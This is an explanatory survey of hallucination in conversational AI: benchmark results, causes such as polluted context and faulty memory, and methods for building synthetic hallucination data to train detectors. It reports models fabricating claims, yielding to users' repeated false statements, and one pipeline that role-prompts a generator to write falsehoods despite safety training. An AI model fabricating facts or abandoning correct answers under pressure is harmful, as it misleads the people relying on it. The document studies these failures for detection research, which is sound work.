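*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures the errors that models make when no falsehood has been planted in the conversation. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user read each conversation and asked two follow-up questions, for three turns in total. The assistants had to give inline citations for their factual claims.

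A judging program based on GPT-5-mini then looked up the sources and read them in full, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as described or didn't fully support the claim. For programming, the judge looked for nonexistent packages and functions and assessed each reply as a whole. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of replies for programming, that were hallucinated in some of the configurations.

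| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |

Even the best configuration, Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time. That figure can include true claims, because a claim fails this test if its citation gives the wrong page number or if one of its details is unsupported. The questions are also deliberately hard, and all the models came out in 2025.

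Web search mainly helped the models cite real sources. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited sources still didn't support 29.5% of its claims. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge's decisions about support matched those of human annotators 87.9% of the time.

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, since some wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. On research questions, the share of wrong first-turn references that reappeared ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Across the seven configurations they list, 137 out of 1,860 reappeared, or about 7%.

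Models reuse their wrong references, but not often enough to show that reuse is the main reason for the rise. A repeated reference could also be the model's best guess both times, whether or not the first one was still in the history.

The follow-up questions may simply have been harder. Fan and colleagues attribute the turn-by-turn drop in the hallucination rate in programming to the questions. Those conversations began with broad requests to build something and then narrowed to repairing a single function, which left less room for invention. In law, the model playing the user had instructions to ask specific questions about precedents and principles, which could easily lead to more obscure material.

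A separate test by Fan and colleagues suggests that a topic's obscurity affects hallucination. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than questions about real but little-known ones, which they often got wrong. Asking the same follow-up question after correcting the first reply would show how much of the rise comes from the earlier errors.

Reasoning helped some models much more than others. The table shows hallucination rates on legal questions at different levels of reasoning effort.

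| Model | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 46.2% | 44.7% | 44.8% |

For GPT-5.2, most of the gain came from turning reasoning on at all. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one, averaging 76.8% across the four subjects compared with 75.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that more reasoning leads to longer, more detailed replies, which leave more room for error. But the rates for law are shares of the claims checked, so longer replies would raise them only if the added claims were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

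Most of these errors are the models' fault, because they could have made fewer claims or expressed uncertainty. With web search, the tools also contribute, because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A careful person who couldn't open a paper would still not have described its contents.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

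People often begin with an incomplete request and add the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which 15 models did six kinds of writing or programming-like tasks. The models performed 39% worse on average when the details came over several messages than when they received the complete request in one.

The paper divides this loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's performance in its best simulated conversations, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst. Suppose a model scores 90 in its best run and 75 in its worst when it has the complete request, but 85 and 40 when the request arrives in pieces. Its aptitude has fallen by 5 points, while its unreliability has risen from 15 to 45. The real models also lost a little aptitude and became much less reliable. They could usually still do the task,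 but often made a mistake and failed to recover from it.

Newer models have the same problem, as Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests of tasks spread over several messages showed.

A wrong answer to a task becomes a hallucination when the model states an early assumption as if the user had said it. For example, a user asks for a quiz about "the Dahl book", and the model assumes *Matilda*. If the user then mentions Willy Wonka and the model replies that they had asked for *Matilda*, the reply contradicts the conversation history. The model is at fault because the history by then contains everything a careful person would need to avoid the error, although a complete request at the start might have prevented it.

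### Users who insist

A user can also put the false statement into the conversation history. Researchers at the University of Arizona exposed seven models to repeated false claims and increasingly argumentative messages (*Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, news release, 2026). GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which suggests that models resist false claims better when their training data cover the subject well.

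DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mainly because it often gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Its ranking may therefore be a poor measure of how easily it is persuaded. The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B. All seven are now old, so the rankings are of limited use for choosing a current assistant.

Four of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This resembles snowballing, since the right answer was available all along. However, a model that gives in to any challenge would also correct its errors, and it would abandon its right answers just as readily, so a fair test has to challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. Some models in the study alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so at least some of their corrections may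 not have lasted.

If the user keeps insisting that Rowling wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and the model finally agrees, the model is at fault, provided it had the right answer from training or from the snippet. Taken literally, though, the definition of an intrinsic hallucination would count the correct reply, "No, Roald Dahl wrote it", as a hallucination, because it contradicts the user's message, which is part of the dialogue history. An evaluator therefore has to treat the user's claims about the world differently from statements about their own wishes, which the model normally has to accept.

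### Retrieved knowledge that does not fit

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the system often has to retrieve a snippet of knowledge before the model can reply. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* that a retrieved snippet can cause a hallucination because it doesn't match the question, or matches but contains extra information. In their account, the dialogue history affects the reply both directly and through the snippet it leads the system to retrieve.

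Their method strengthens the direct effect. At each step, the model computes its probabilities once with the full history and once with only the user's latest message, keeping the snippet both times. The software then picks the token with the highest value of

p(token | full history, snippet) − λ · p(token | latest message, snippet)

This lowers the score of tokens that the snippet would make likely regardless of the earlier conversation. Suppose a user has been discussing the 2005 film of *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and asks, "When did it come out?" The retrieved snippet gives the dates of both the film and the book. The probabilities below are invented.

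| Candidate | Full history | Latest message only | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.3 | Score, λ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (film) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.375 | 0.428 |
| 1964 (book) | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.290 | 0.437 |

The model would ordinarily pick 1964, the wrong date. With λ at 1 or 0.3, the method picks 2005, but with λ at 0.09 it picks 1964 again. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, λ started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.3 after each token, to keep the subtraction from damaging the rest of the sentence. The method would therefore help if the reply began with the date, but would hardly help in "It came out in 2005", where the date comes after four other words.

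In tests on Chinese conversations about films, music and travel, the method reportedly reduced hallucination without significantly harming the conversation. This suggests that the models sometimes had the information they needed but relied too heavily on the snippet. A careful person could ignore the extra information, so the model is at fault for those errors. If the retriever returns a page that wrongly credits Rowling, and nothing else in the input contradicts it, the system is at fault.

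### Errors passed between modules

Task-oriented systems have more chances for error because each module works on another's output. In *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains*, Pan, Cadamuro and Groh used ChatGPT for four modules and tested it on 500 samples from conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions. Each output received three human labels, and the majority determined whether it was hallucinated.

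| Module | Its job | Hallucinated outputs | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain detector | Identify the kind of service | 6.0% | Chooses "attraction" when a customer wants a taxi to a museum |
| State tracker | Record what the customer wants | 17.0% | Records the name of a museum as an area of town |
| Dialogue policy | Decide what to tell or ask the customer | 28.8% | Recommends Middle Eastern food when the database has no suitable restaurant |
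| Response generator | Put the decision into words | 17.6% | Offers several cheap guesthouses when it should ask which area the customer prefers |

In these examples, each module received correct input, so none of its errors came from another module. In a working system, errors from all four modules would accumulate. If they were independent, all four modules would be right in about 46% of turns (0.940 × 0.830 × 0.712 × 0.824). This is only a rough illustration, because errors probably cluster in difficult requests, and some would never affect what the customer reads.

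Pan and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly enough to include choosing the wrong kind of service. This is a classification error, and many researchers wouldn't call it a hallucination until the customer received a false statement, but it can easily lead to one. If the policy module selects a nonexistent restaurant to recommend, a response generator that puts this recommendation into words is faithful to its input. The fault lies in the policy module's model and in a design that doesn't check the model's decision against the database.

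### Faulty memory

Assistants that remember users across conversations have to decide what to store, update it when it goes out of date, and use it to answer later questions. *HaluMem* (2025) tests these three operations separately. Most earlier tests scored only the final answer, which makes it hard to tell which operation caused an error.

Suppose a user says that they have moved from Leeds to York, and a week later the assistant recommends a bookshop in Leeds. The memory system may have failed to store the move, stored it without removing the old address, or supplied the right address, which the model then failed to use. Only the last is an error by the model that wrote the recommendation. A careful person given the wrong address, without the original conversation, would have recommended Leeds too.

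*HaluMem* reports weaknesses at every stage in several advanced memory systems. The systems missed information, stored it inaccurately, had trouble with updates and distracting material, and gave unreliable answers. A stored error can do more lasting damage than an error in a single chat because it can affect every later conversation, and the user may never see the faulty entry.

### Errors in the context

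Software can also put text into a model's input by mistake. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal assistant that had been in continuous use since March 2026 and ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily summaries. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that the automatic checks had missed, four of which involved fabrication.

| What went wrong first | What the user received | At fault |
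|---|---|---|
| Error messages ended up where the model expected notes | An analysis of an invented crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | System and model |
| The system stored an alert in the chat as an ordinary assistant message | Invented instructions to change a security setting, in reply to an unrelated question | System and model |
| The call to the model failed | Leftover headings, presented as a weekly review | System |
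| The system supplied a list of relevant research papers without explaining what it was for | An announcement of a software release that had not happened | Mainly the model |

The last column judges each case by what a careful person would have done. Wu instead blames the system for all four, arguing that the model was continuing its input fluently, as it had been trained to do. That is a good reason to repair the system, but it doesn't excuse the model in all four cases. A careful person who found "HTTP Error 400" among their notes would have reported a technical fault, and nobody could reasonably conclude from a list of papers that a new version had come out.

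The weekly review doesn't fit Wu's explanation because it isn't a language model's hallucination. A simple backup script produced it after the model failed to respond. Polluted context caused at most three of the four fabrications, and in the case of the papers the context was true.

The Hugging Face incident shows how an error can spread through several programs. A malformed character in some collected text cut a request short, and the server rejected it. A logging function wrote the resulting error message to the channel meant for results, and another program stored it as if it were a result. The model that combined the stored notes then turned the error messages into a confidently worded piece of industry news. Redirecting the log messages to a separate channel was enough to keep them from being stored as results.

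The system had 4,286 automated tests, but people noticed about 70% of the 22 incidents by reading what the assistant sent them. Wu later labelled the sources in the model's input by credibility and added instructions against fabrication. In one affected job, the targeted kinds of unsupported claim fell by 53% to 92%. The instructions banned some of the wording involved, so part of the drop may be a change of phrasing. These findings also come from a single system. Wu classified its failures with help from Claude, the AI assistant used to build it, and had no independent annotators.

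## How do run-time hallucinations differ from synthetic ones?

A run-time hallucination is one that a model produces, without being asked to, while doing its ordinary task. In Wu's study, for example, the assistant invented a crisis at Hugging Face during a routine job. A synthetic hallucination is an error that someone makes on purpose, usually to train or test a detector, which is a program or prompted model that judges whether a reply contains a hallucination.

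The same reply can be a run-time or a synthetic hallucination, depending on how it was produced. If a user asks a chatbot about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* and it answers "J. K. Rowling wrote it", that is a run-time hallucination. If a researcher created the same sentence by changing the name in the correct reply, "Roald Dahl wrote it", it is synthetic.

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) use the term "run-time hallucinations" only in passing in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. Other researchers call such errors natural, organic or authentic. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* uses "organic" and gives an example from a conversation about bowling. According to the knowledge snippet, three consecutive strikes make a "turkey", but the reply generated by the model Llama 2 13B gives the number as four.

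### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic data

Researchers can also provoke errors without writing them. Belikova and Rykov therefore sort datasets into three classes:

- **Natural:** researchers collect replies from a model doing its intended task and look for hallucinations afterwards. Examples are RAGTruth, SHROOM and the summarisation dataset FRANK.
- **Semi-natural:** the model makes the errors itself, but under conditions that researchers chose to make errors more likely. PsiloQA withholds the text needed to answer its questions, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause failures.
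- **Synthetic:** researchers create the errors or the misleading evidence directly. HADES alters source text, FAVA-Bench inserts factual errors, HaluEval has a model write false replies, and FaithEval supplies inconsistent, unanswerable or counterfactual contexts.

The Rowling reply would be natural if a chatbot gave it in ordinary conversation, and semi-natural if a researcher had deleted Dahl's name from the snippet before asking the question.

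The boundaries between the classes are not sharp. FaithEval and PsiloQA both tamper with the evidence but fall into different classes, and one dataset can contain two kinds of data. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains both synthetic replies and 5,000 genuine ChatGPT replies to general requests. To collect the genuine replies, the researchers sampled three replies to each of 52,000 requests and kept the requests whose replies differed most, since disagreement between samples is a sign of hallucination. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the genuine replies, or 19.5%. This part of HaluEval fits the semi-natural class, and the 19.5% does not estimate how often ChatGPT hallucinated in general.

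Even the "organic" replies in the *Electric Sheep* paper are partly semi-natural, because the researchers chose the sampling settings and the number of examples in the prompt to get both good and bad replies. Of the 924 dialogue replies, 70% contained a hallucination. The main BEGIN benchmark is closer to the natural class because Dziri and colleagues took its replies from systems answering ordinary test conversations.

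### Why make hallucinations on purpose?

One reason to use synthetic hallucinations is that they cost less. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) paid an average of $0.20 for each reply that people labelled, and $0.006 to $0.008 for each synthetic reply that GPT-4 wrote. The saving shrinks if people have to check the results. The *Electric Sheep* paper used ChatGPT to introduce errors into knowledge snippets, but the researchers had to edit so many of them by hand that they called the process inefficient.

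Some kinds of error are also very rare. Das and colleagues report that one kind of entity error occurs in 0.2% of replies under greedy decoding. At that rate, people would have to label about 50,000 replies to find 100 examples, which would cost $10,000 at 20 cents per reply. A program can generate as many examples of each kind as a researcher wants.

A new application may have no recorded errors. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) used four datasets from systems at the travel company Expedia, all containing only correct examples. They agree that naturally occurring errors are more valuable, but argue that developers can't wait for enough of them and already make up test cases routinely when building software.

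Labels also go out of date. When a developer switches language models, the new model may make different mistakes. Paying people again to label its replies costs much more than rerunning a program that generates synthetic errors.

Finally, synthetic errors are inserted deliberately, so their exact locations are known. *Neural Path Hunter* needed a detector that flags individual words, but no suitable labelled data existed. It created errors by replacing names in replies, which provided a label for every word without anyone having to read the replies.

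### Swapping names

*Neural Path Hunter* created synthetic errors by altering human replies from OpenDialKG in two ways. For 60% of the errors, a program replaced each entity with another of the same type that appeared neither in the nearby part of the knowledge graph nor in the dialogue history. This could turn "Roald Dahl wrote it" into "J. K. Rowling wrote it". For the other 40%, the program swapped the subject and object of a fact. In the paper's example, "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" becomes "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". A reader can reject that sentence without looking at the snippet, so it is of little use for training a detector to check facts.

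Das and colleagues thought that these swaps would miss subtler errors, so they built a collection called FADE in which the program chooses the new name by similarity. It works as follows:

1. Gather everything the knowledge graph records about each entity into a short document.
2. Use the facts about the original entity as search queries, and score the documents with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words.
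3. Take the highest-scoring entity of the same type for a subtle error, or the lowest-scoring one for an obvious error.
4. Reject the candidate and try the next if it is the original entity, is already in the conversation, or is one hop from the original in the graph.

For Dahl, the top candidate might be another children's novelist, and the bottom one might be a footballer. Variants of the procedure produce the other kinds of entity error that Das and colleagues identified.

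For each kind of error, the program could alter only about 8,500 to 22,900 of the 77,430 replies, because many replies had no entity with a usable path in the graph. Das and colleagues then mixed these errors in several proportions, one of which copied the frequencies they had observed in GPT-2's replies. A synthetic dataset can therefore have a realistic mixture of errors even though a program made all of them.

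Both methods treat the original human reply as the faithful example, although more than half of OpenDialKG's human replies mention an unsupported entity. A detector's training data will therefore contain many unsupported entities labeled "faithful".

### Changing the knowledge

A faithful reply becomes a hallucination if someone changes the snippet behind it. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DialFact*, used this idea in a training set called AugWow, which they built from Wizard of Wikipedia. It has three kinds of examples:

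- **Supported:** 46,934 human replies with their original evidence.
- **Refuted:** 38,895 replies with an added negation, a swapped entity or an adjective replaced by its opposite. "Roald Dahl did not write it" would be one.
- **Not enough information:** 40,000 examples, some of which pair an unchanged reply with unrelated evidence. For the rest, the chatbot BlenderBot wrote a reply from random evidence.

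For BEGIN-Adversarial, a training set of about 8,000 examples, Dziri and colleagues often corrupted the snippet before giving it to a GPT-2 model to write a reply. They swapped the subject and object, or replaced up to two verbs or two entities. They judged the reply against the original snippet. If GPT-2 had replied correctly despite the corrupted snippet, the example would have the wrong label, but their manual inspection suggested that the method usually worked.

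*Electric Sheep* left the reply unchanged and altered the snippet afterwards. One human reply calls Elvis Presley one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The original snippet calls him one of the century's most significant cultural icons, while the altered one calls him one of its "least well-known musicians".

The table applies these methods to the question about *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

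| Method | Snippet behind the reply | Snippet shown to the detector | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugWow, unrelated evidence | Names Dahl | Describes sharks | "Roald Dahl wrote it." |
| BEGIN-Adversarial, corrupted snippet | Names Rowling | Names Dahl | "J. K. Rowling wrote it." |
| *Electric Sheep* paper, altered snippet | Names Dahl | Names Rowling | "Roald Dahl wrote it." |

The reply about Dahl is true in both rows where it appears, so these examples train a detector to find replies that the snippet contradicts or doesn't support, rather than false replies. In the BEGIN-Adversarial row, the model was faithful to the snippet it received. Its reply counts as a hallucination only because the researchers compared it with a different snippet.

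BEGIN-Adversarial also contains off-topic replies. To make these hard to spot, Dziri and colleagues took human replies from other conversations that started with the same topic word. For example, the remark that chocolate is made from cocoa could be taken from one conversation about chocolate and used in another.

### Telling a model to err

Language models can write false replies on request. For the dialogue part of HaluEval, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT the dialogue history, the relevant knowledge and the true reply for 10,000 examples from OpenDialKG. They told it to write a reply that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" by replacing the true entity with a highly similar one, a dissimilar one, or one of a different type.

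The researchers ran each request in two ways, once with all the instructions together and once with the instructions spread over a conversation. ChatGPT then picked the better of the two false replies. For this step, the researchers prompted it to find the correct reply and gave it examples in which one reply was right. In the real cases both were wrong, so they expected ChatGPT to choose the one closer to the truth. For the Dahl question, it might pick "J. K. Rowling wrote it" over a reply naming a writer of legal textbooks.

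This selection makes the test harder by design and probably affects which errors remain. Of the 10,000 final replies, 8,330 contain a highly similar entity, 1,196 a dissimilar one and 474 an entity of a different type.

Jing and colleagues had GPT-4o either change a fact or add an irrelevant one. For example, one correct sentence gives the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. The contradictory version gives 899.50, while the extended version keeps the right price and adds that it is roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. The two datasets of customer-support summaries shared one set of instructions, and the other two each had their own. The researchers found that general instructions could produce errors that were too easy to detect, so they asked for specific mistakes, such as confusing the number of bedrooms with the number of bathrooms.

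### Rewriting the system's own replies

All but one of the methods so far start mainly from human-written text, but the system a detector will monitor may write quite differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from the system's own replies. GPT-4 rewrote each reply into one hallucinated version and one faithful version.

To make the hallucinated version, GPT-4 had to remove, replace or add a small detail while keeping the length about the same. If the reply already contained a hallucination, GPT-4 had to make it harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues gave it no list of error types because they wanted more variety than entity swaps provide. To make the faithful version, GPT-4 had to remove or replace anything that the snippet and the history didn't support.

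Suppose the system answers, "Roald Dahl wrote it, and it was his first book." The faithful version might be "Roald Dahl wrote it, and it came out in 1964", and the hallucinated version might be "Roald Dahl wrote it, and it was his last book." Both versions keep most of the system's wording.

Human annotators judged 41 of the original replies in a sample of 100 faithful. After GPT-4 tried to make all 100 faithful, they judged 51 faithful, because it had repaired 11 of the 59 hallucinated replies and made one faithful reply unfaithful. About half of the examples labelled "faithful" were therefore wrong by the annotators' standard, whereas 95 of the 100 deliberately hallucinated versions contained a hallucination.

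For OpenDialKG, GPT-4 also wrote the original replies, so the rewrites may match their style more closely than they would if the system used a different model.

### How style gives the answer away

A detector learns whatever separates the good replies from the bad ones in its training data, which may not be the hallucination. In HaluEval's dialogue data, people wrote the good replies and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so a detector could score well by recognising machine writing, without using the snippet. Once the detector is in use, every reply comes from a machine, so such a detector might flag "Roald Dahl wrote it" as readily as "J. K. Rowling wrote it".

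Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and reply length could provide another. Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to add no more than about five words when it wrote false answers and summaries, but set no limit for dialogue replies. If the false replies came out longer, a detector could learn to flag long replies as false.

Some shortcuts are particular phrases. When GPT-4o added irrelevant facts for Jing and colleagues, it sometimes did so with a comparison. In one example, a customer was satisfied with an explanation, "much like how Jane Goodall felt content" after studying chimpanzees. All four humorous examples printed in the paper use "much like", so a detector that looked only for those two words would catch them all, though they aren't a random sample.

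The choice of faithful examples can cause the same problem. For BEGIN-Adversarial, Dziri and colleagues used human replies as faithful examples only if they contained no first-person pronouns and shared at least a quarter of their words with the snippet. These rules exclude a lot of chit-chat, but a detector could learn to treat the word "I" as a sign of hallucination.

Gupta and colleagues checked their DialFact benchmark for phrases that give away the label. For each pair of neighbouring words *w* and each label *l*, they calculated

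LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) · log( p(*l*|*w*) / p(*l*) )

This score, called local mutual information, is high when a pair is common and mostly occurs with one label. The pairs with the highest scores for refuted claims were mostly about particular topics, such as "visible light", and none was an obvious negation. But among the claims people had written, 95% of those containing "only one" were refuted.

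In a further check, a detector trained on AugWow without any evidence did no better than guessing on DialFact. This suggests that the clues it learned from AugWow don't help on DialFact, but a detector trained on DialFact itself might still learn other clues there.

*Electric Sheep* alters only the snippet, so the same reply can appear as both a good and a bad example. This removes shortcuts in the wording of the reply. The altered snippet can still look odd, for example when it describes someone as one of the least well-known musicians of a century, which few encyclopedias would do.

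### The pipeline of Xie and colleagues

Xie and colleagues, at Amazon, had language models write the errors but tried to make their style match the good replies. Their process has five steps:

1. A person chooses the kinds of error, called patterns, and writes a description and an example of each.
2. Claude 3 Sonnet reads the good replies in batches and describes their style. It then merges these descriptions until only a short list remains.
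3. A generator model receives a conversation, its good reply, one pattern with the example, and the style list as writing guidelines. It explains its reasoning and writes three false candidates.
4. A judge model scores each candidate from 1 to 10. More hallucinated content and greater plausibility both raise the score, and the highest-scoring candidate goes into the dataset.
5. The generator and judge repeat this for the other patterns.

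Models trained to be safe may refuse to write falsehoods, so the generator's prompt gives it the role of a "hallucination response generator" and lets it write without constraints. The judge scores replies instead of choosing between them because their order may influence a model's choice. In the experiments, the same model was both generator and judge.

The table shows the three patterns. In Xie and colleagues' example, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". In the good reply, the speaker says that Chris Brown sings the song and that it came out in 2010, but that they aren't sure what "3x" means.

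| Pattern | Xie and colleagues' example | Possible reply to the Dahl question |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent entity | LeBron James sings it, and it came out in 2010 | "LeBron James wrote it." |
| Irrelevant content | In mathematics, 3x means three times | "Chocolate is made from cocoa." |
| Nonsensical response | Chris Brown sings it, and it came out in 2010 | "Sounds good." |

The examples don't fit their labels very well. The "irrelevant" reply is the only one that tries to answer the user's question. The "nonsensical" reply makes sense but omits the admission that the speaker doesn't know the meaning. The generator receives these examples to imitate, so its replies may not match the names of the patterns.

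The judge's two criteria can also conflict. "LeBron James wrote it" departs further from the truth than "J. K. Rowling wrote it", but it is less plausible, and the prompt doesn't specify which matters more.

The style list also covers content. For OpenDialKG, it includes short replies, contractions and a friendly tone, as well as relevance to the conversation and factual knowledge. A generator can't follow the last two guidelines while writing an irrelevant or false reply, so the prompt gives the pattern priority when it conflicts with the list.

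Xie and colleagues ran the pipeline on 1,000 conversations from each of three collections: OpenDialKG, the film-recommendation dataset ReDial, and SalesBot, in which small talk leads into a task such as booking. For each collection, a generator wrote 9,000 candidates and the judge kept 3,000. Adding the 1,000 good replies made a dataset of 4,000. The researchers used six models in turn as the generator and, because each had a different writing style, also tried mixing their output.

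To check the style matching, Xie and colleagues measured the distance between the false replies and the good ones, averaging three statistical measures. The style guidelines reduced this distance by 12.0% on OpenDialKG, 11.5% on ReDial and 6.8% on SalesBot. The false replies were also closer to the good ones, on average, than replies made by HaluEval's method. Xie and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent, but HaluEval's replies were closer on ReDial and SalesBot by one of the measures, which compares how word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones.

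The pipeline can produce any error that someone thinks to describe, including faults that many researchers wouldn't call hallucinations. In another version, a model generated five patterns, but it was given only good replies and no record of actual errors. In each main dataset, three quarters of the replies are false, divided equally among the three patterns. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a working system may produce these errors in very different proportions, and that their patterns may leave out some kinds.

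## How well do synthetic hallucinations match those that occur in use?

A detector trained on synthetic hallucinations may miss the errors that users receive, either because the synthetic errors are of the wrong kinds or because the detector learned a shortcut that works only on its training data. Checking for either problem requires a collection of errors from real use to compare with.

### Hallucinations in logged conversations

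In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built such a collection, AuthenHallu, from a public log of a million conversations between people and language models. They avoided questions written or collected by researchers, which they consider simpler and more uniform than the questions people ask in practice.

AuthenHallu uses English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, excluding unsafe conversations and those with very short or very long questions. It groups the remaining 48,000 or so by topic and drops the groups about writing stories or code, because such replies are hard to judge objectively. It then takes 400 conversations from the other groups, choosing the most typical ones in each. The dataset therefore represents short factual chats fairly well, but it has no long conversations and probably few unusual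 requests.

Ren and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if it was incorrect or inconsistent with the context or the user's input. Three annotators labelled half of the conversations, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.59), and one of them labelled the other half alone. The annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) and in 40.8% of the conversations. The table sorts these replies into the three classes from *Siren's Song*.

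| Class | Replies | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | 157 | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | 85 | 33.9% |
| Context-conflicting | 9 | 3.6% |

The input-conflicting class includes some replies that are merely irrelevant. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamines and the model describes what they are. The annotators counted this as a hallucination because it didn't answer the question. Leaving out the whole class would reduce the rate to 20.8%, but it would also exclude replies that do contradict the user's input. Context-conflicting replies are probably rare because the conversations are short, and a model has little to contradict after one exchange.

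Hallucination was most common in questions about mathematics and about dates and times, at 60% each. Synthetic sets built on OpenDialKG are unlikely to represent these errors well, because its conversations are about films, books, music and sport.

The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so 31.4% is a poor estimate for current assistants. More recent figures can't simply replace it, because they measure other things. Fan and colleagues' rate of about 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search is a share of the claims in answers to deliberately hard questions. Hong and colleagues report factual errors in 6.8% of replies that had already disappointed users.

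### Which errors the synthetic sets contain

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a chatbot's replies to create synthetic errors, and they also compared the kinds of error in different datasets. To collect run-time errors, they had GPT-4 act as a chatbot in OpenDialKG conversations, gave it the relevant facts in its prompt and told it to be faithful to them. Crowd workers judged 402 of its replies and found that 183, or 45.5%, were not fully supported. GPT-4 made these errors without being told to, but no real users took part.

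The table gives the percentage of errors of each kind in the chatbot's replies and in three synthetic sets. Adding an attribute could mean calling *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* Dahl's best-selling book when the snippet doesn't mention sales. Naming J. K. Rowling as its author would add a new entity.

| Kind of error | GPT-4 chatbot | Zhang and colleagues' method | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
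| Adds an attribute to an entity | 54.0 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Adds or changes a relation | 7.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 9.9 |
| Adds a new entity | 5.0 | 16.0 | 37.0 | 67.5 |
| Claims knowledge or an ability that the system lacks | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Makes another error of inference | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| None of these | 31.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |

FADE is the least realistic of the three by this comparison. Two thirds of its errors introduce a new entity, which GPT-4 rarely did. Das and colleagues designed FADE around the wrong names they had seen in GPT-2's replies, so it may have matched the models of its time better.

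Many of GPT-4's errors may also be harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the chatbot correctly says that Robert Downey Jr. starred in *Zodiac* with Jake Gyllenhaal, then adds "Quite a gripping film!" The supplied facts don't support that remark, but few users would object to it.

To summarise each comparison in one number, Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

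D(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) · ln( *P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*) )

Here *P*(*i*) is the share of synthetic errors that are of kind *i*, and *Q*(*i*) is the same share for the chatbot's errors. The result is zero if all the shares match, and it has no upper limit. For new entities in FADE, the term is 0.675 × ln(0.675/0.050), or about 1.76. For added attributes it is 0.156 × ln(0.156/0.540), or about −0.19. The six terms add up to roughly the published figure for FADE, 1.527. The divergence is 0.671 for HaluEval and 0.340 for Zhang and colleagues' method.

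The KL divergence depends on which set comes first, and this order gives little weight to kinds of error that the synthetic data leave out. Errors that fit no category make up 31% of the chatbot's errors but only 5% of those from Zhang and colleagues' method, yet they contribute just −0.09 to the divergence. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives such differences more weight. The divergences calculated from the table are then about 0.44 for Zhang and colleagues' method, 0.90 for HaluEval and 1.16 for FADE. The ranking stays the same, but most of the divergence for Zhang and colleagues' method now comes from the uncategorised errors.

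The biggest weakness of the comparison is that nearly a third of the chatbot's errors are described only as "something else", so nobody can write instructions for producing more of them. The divergence also measures only differences in category sizes. Two sets could both have 54% added attributes and still differ in how plausible, important or easy to detect those attributes are.

### How to read a detector's score

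Most studies of detectors report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

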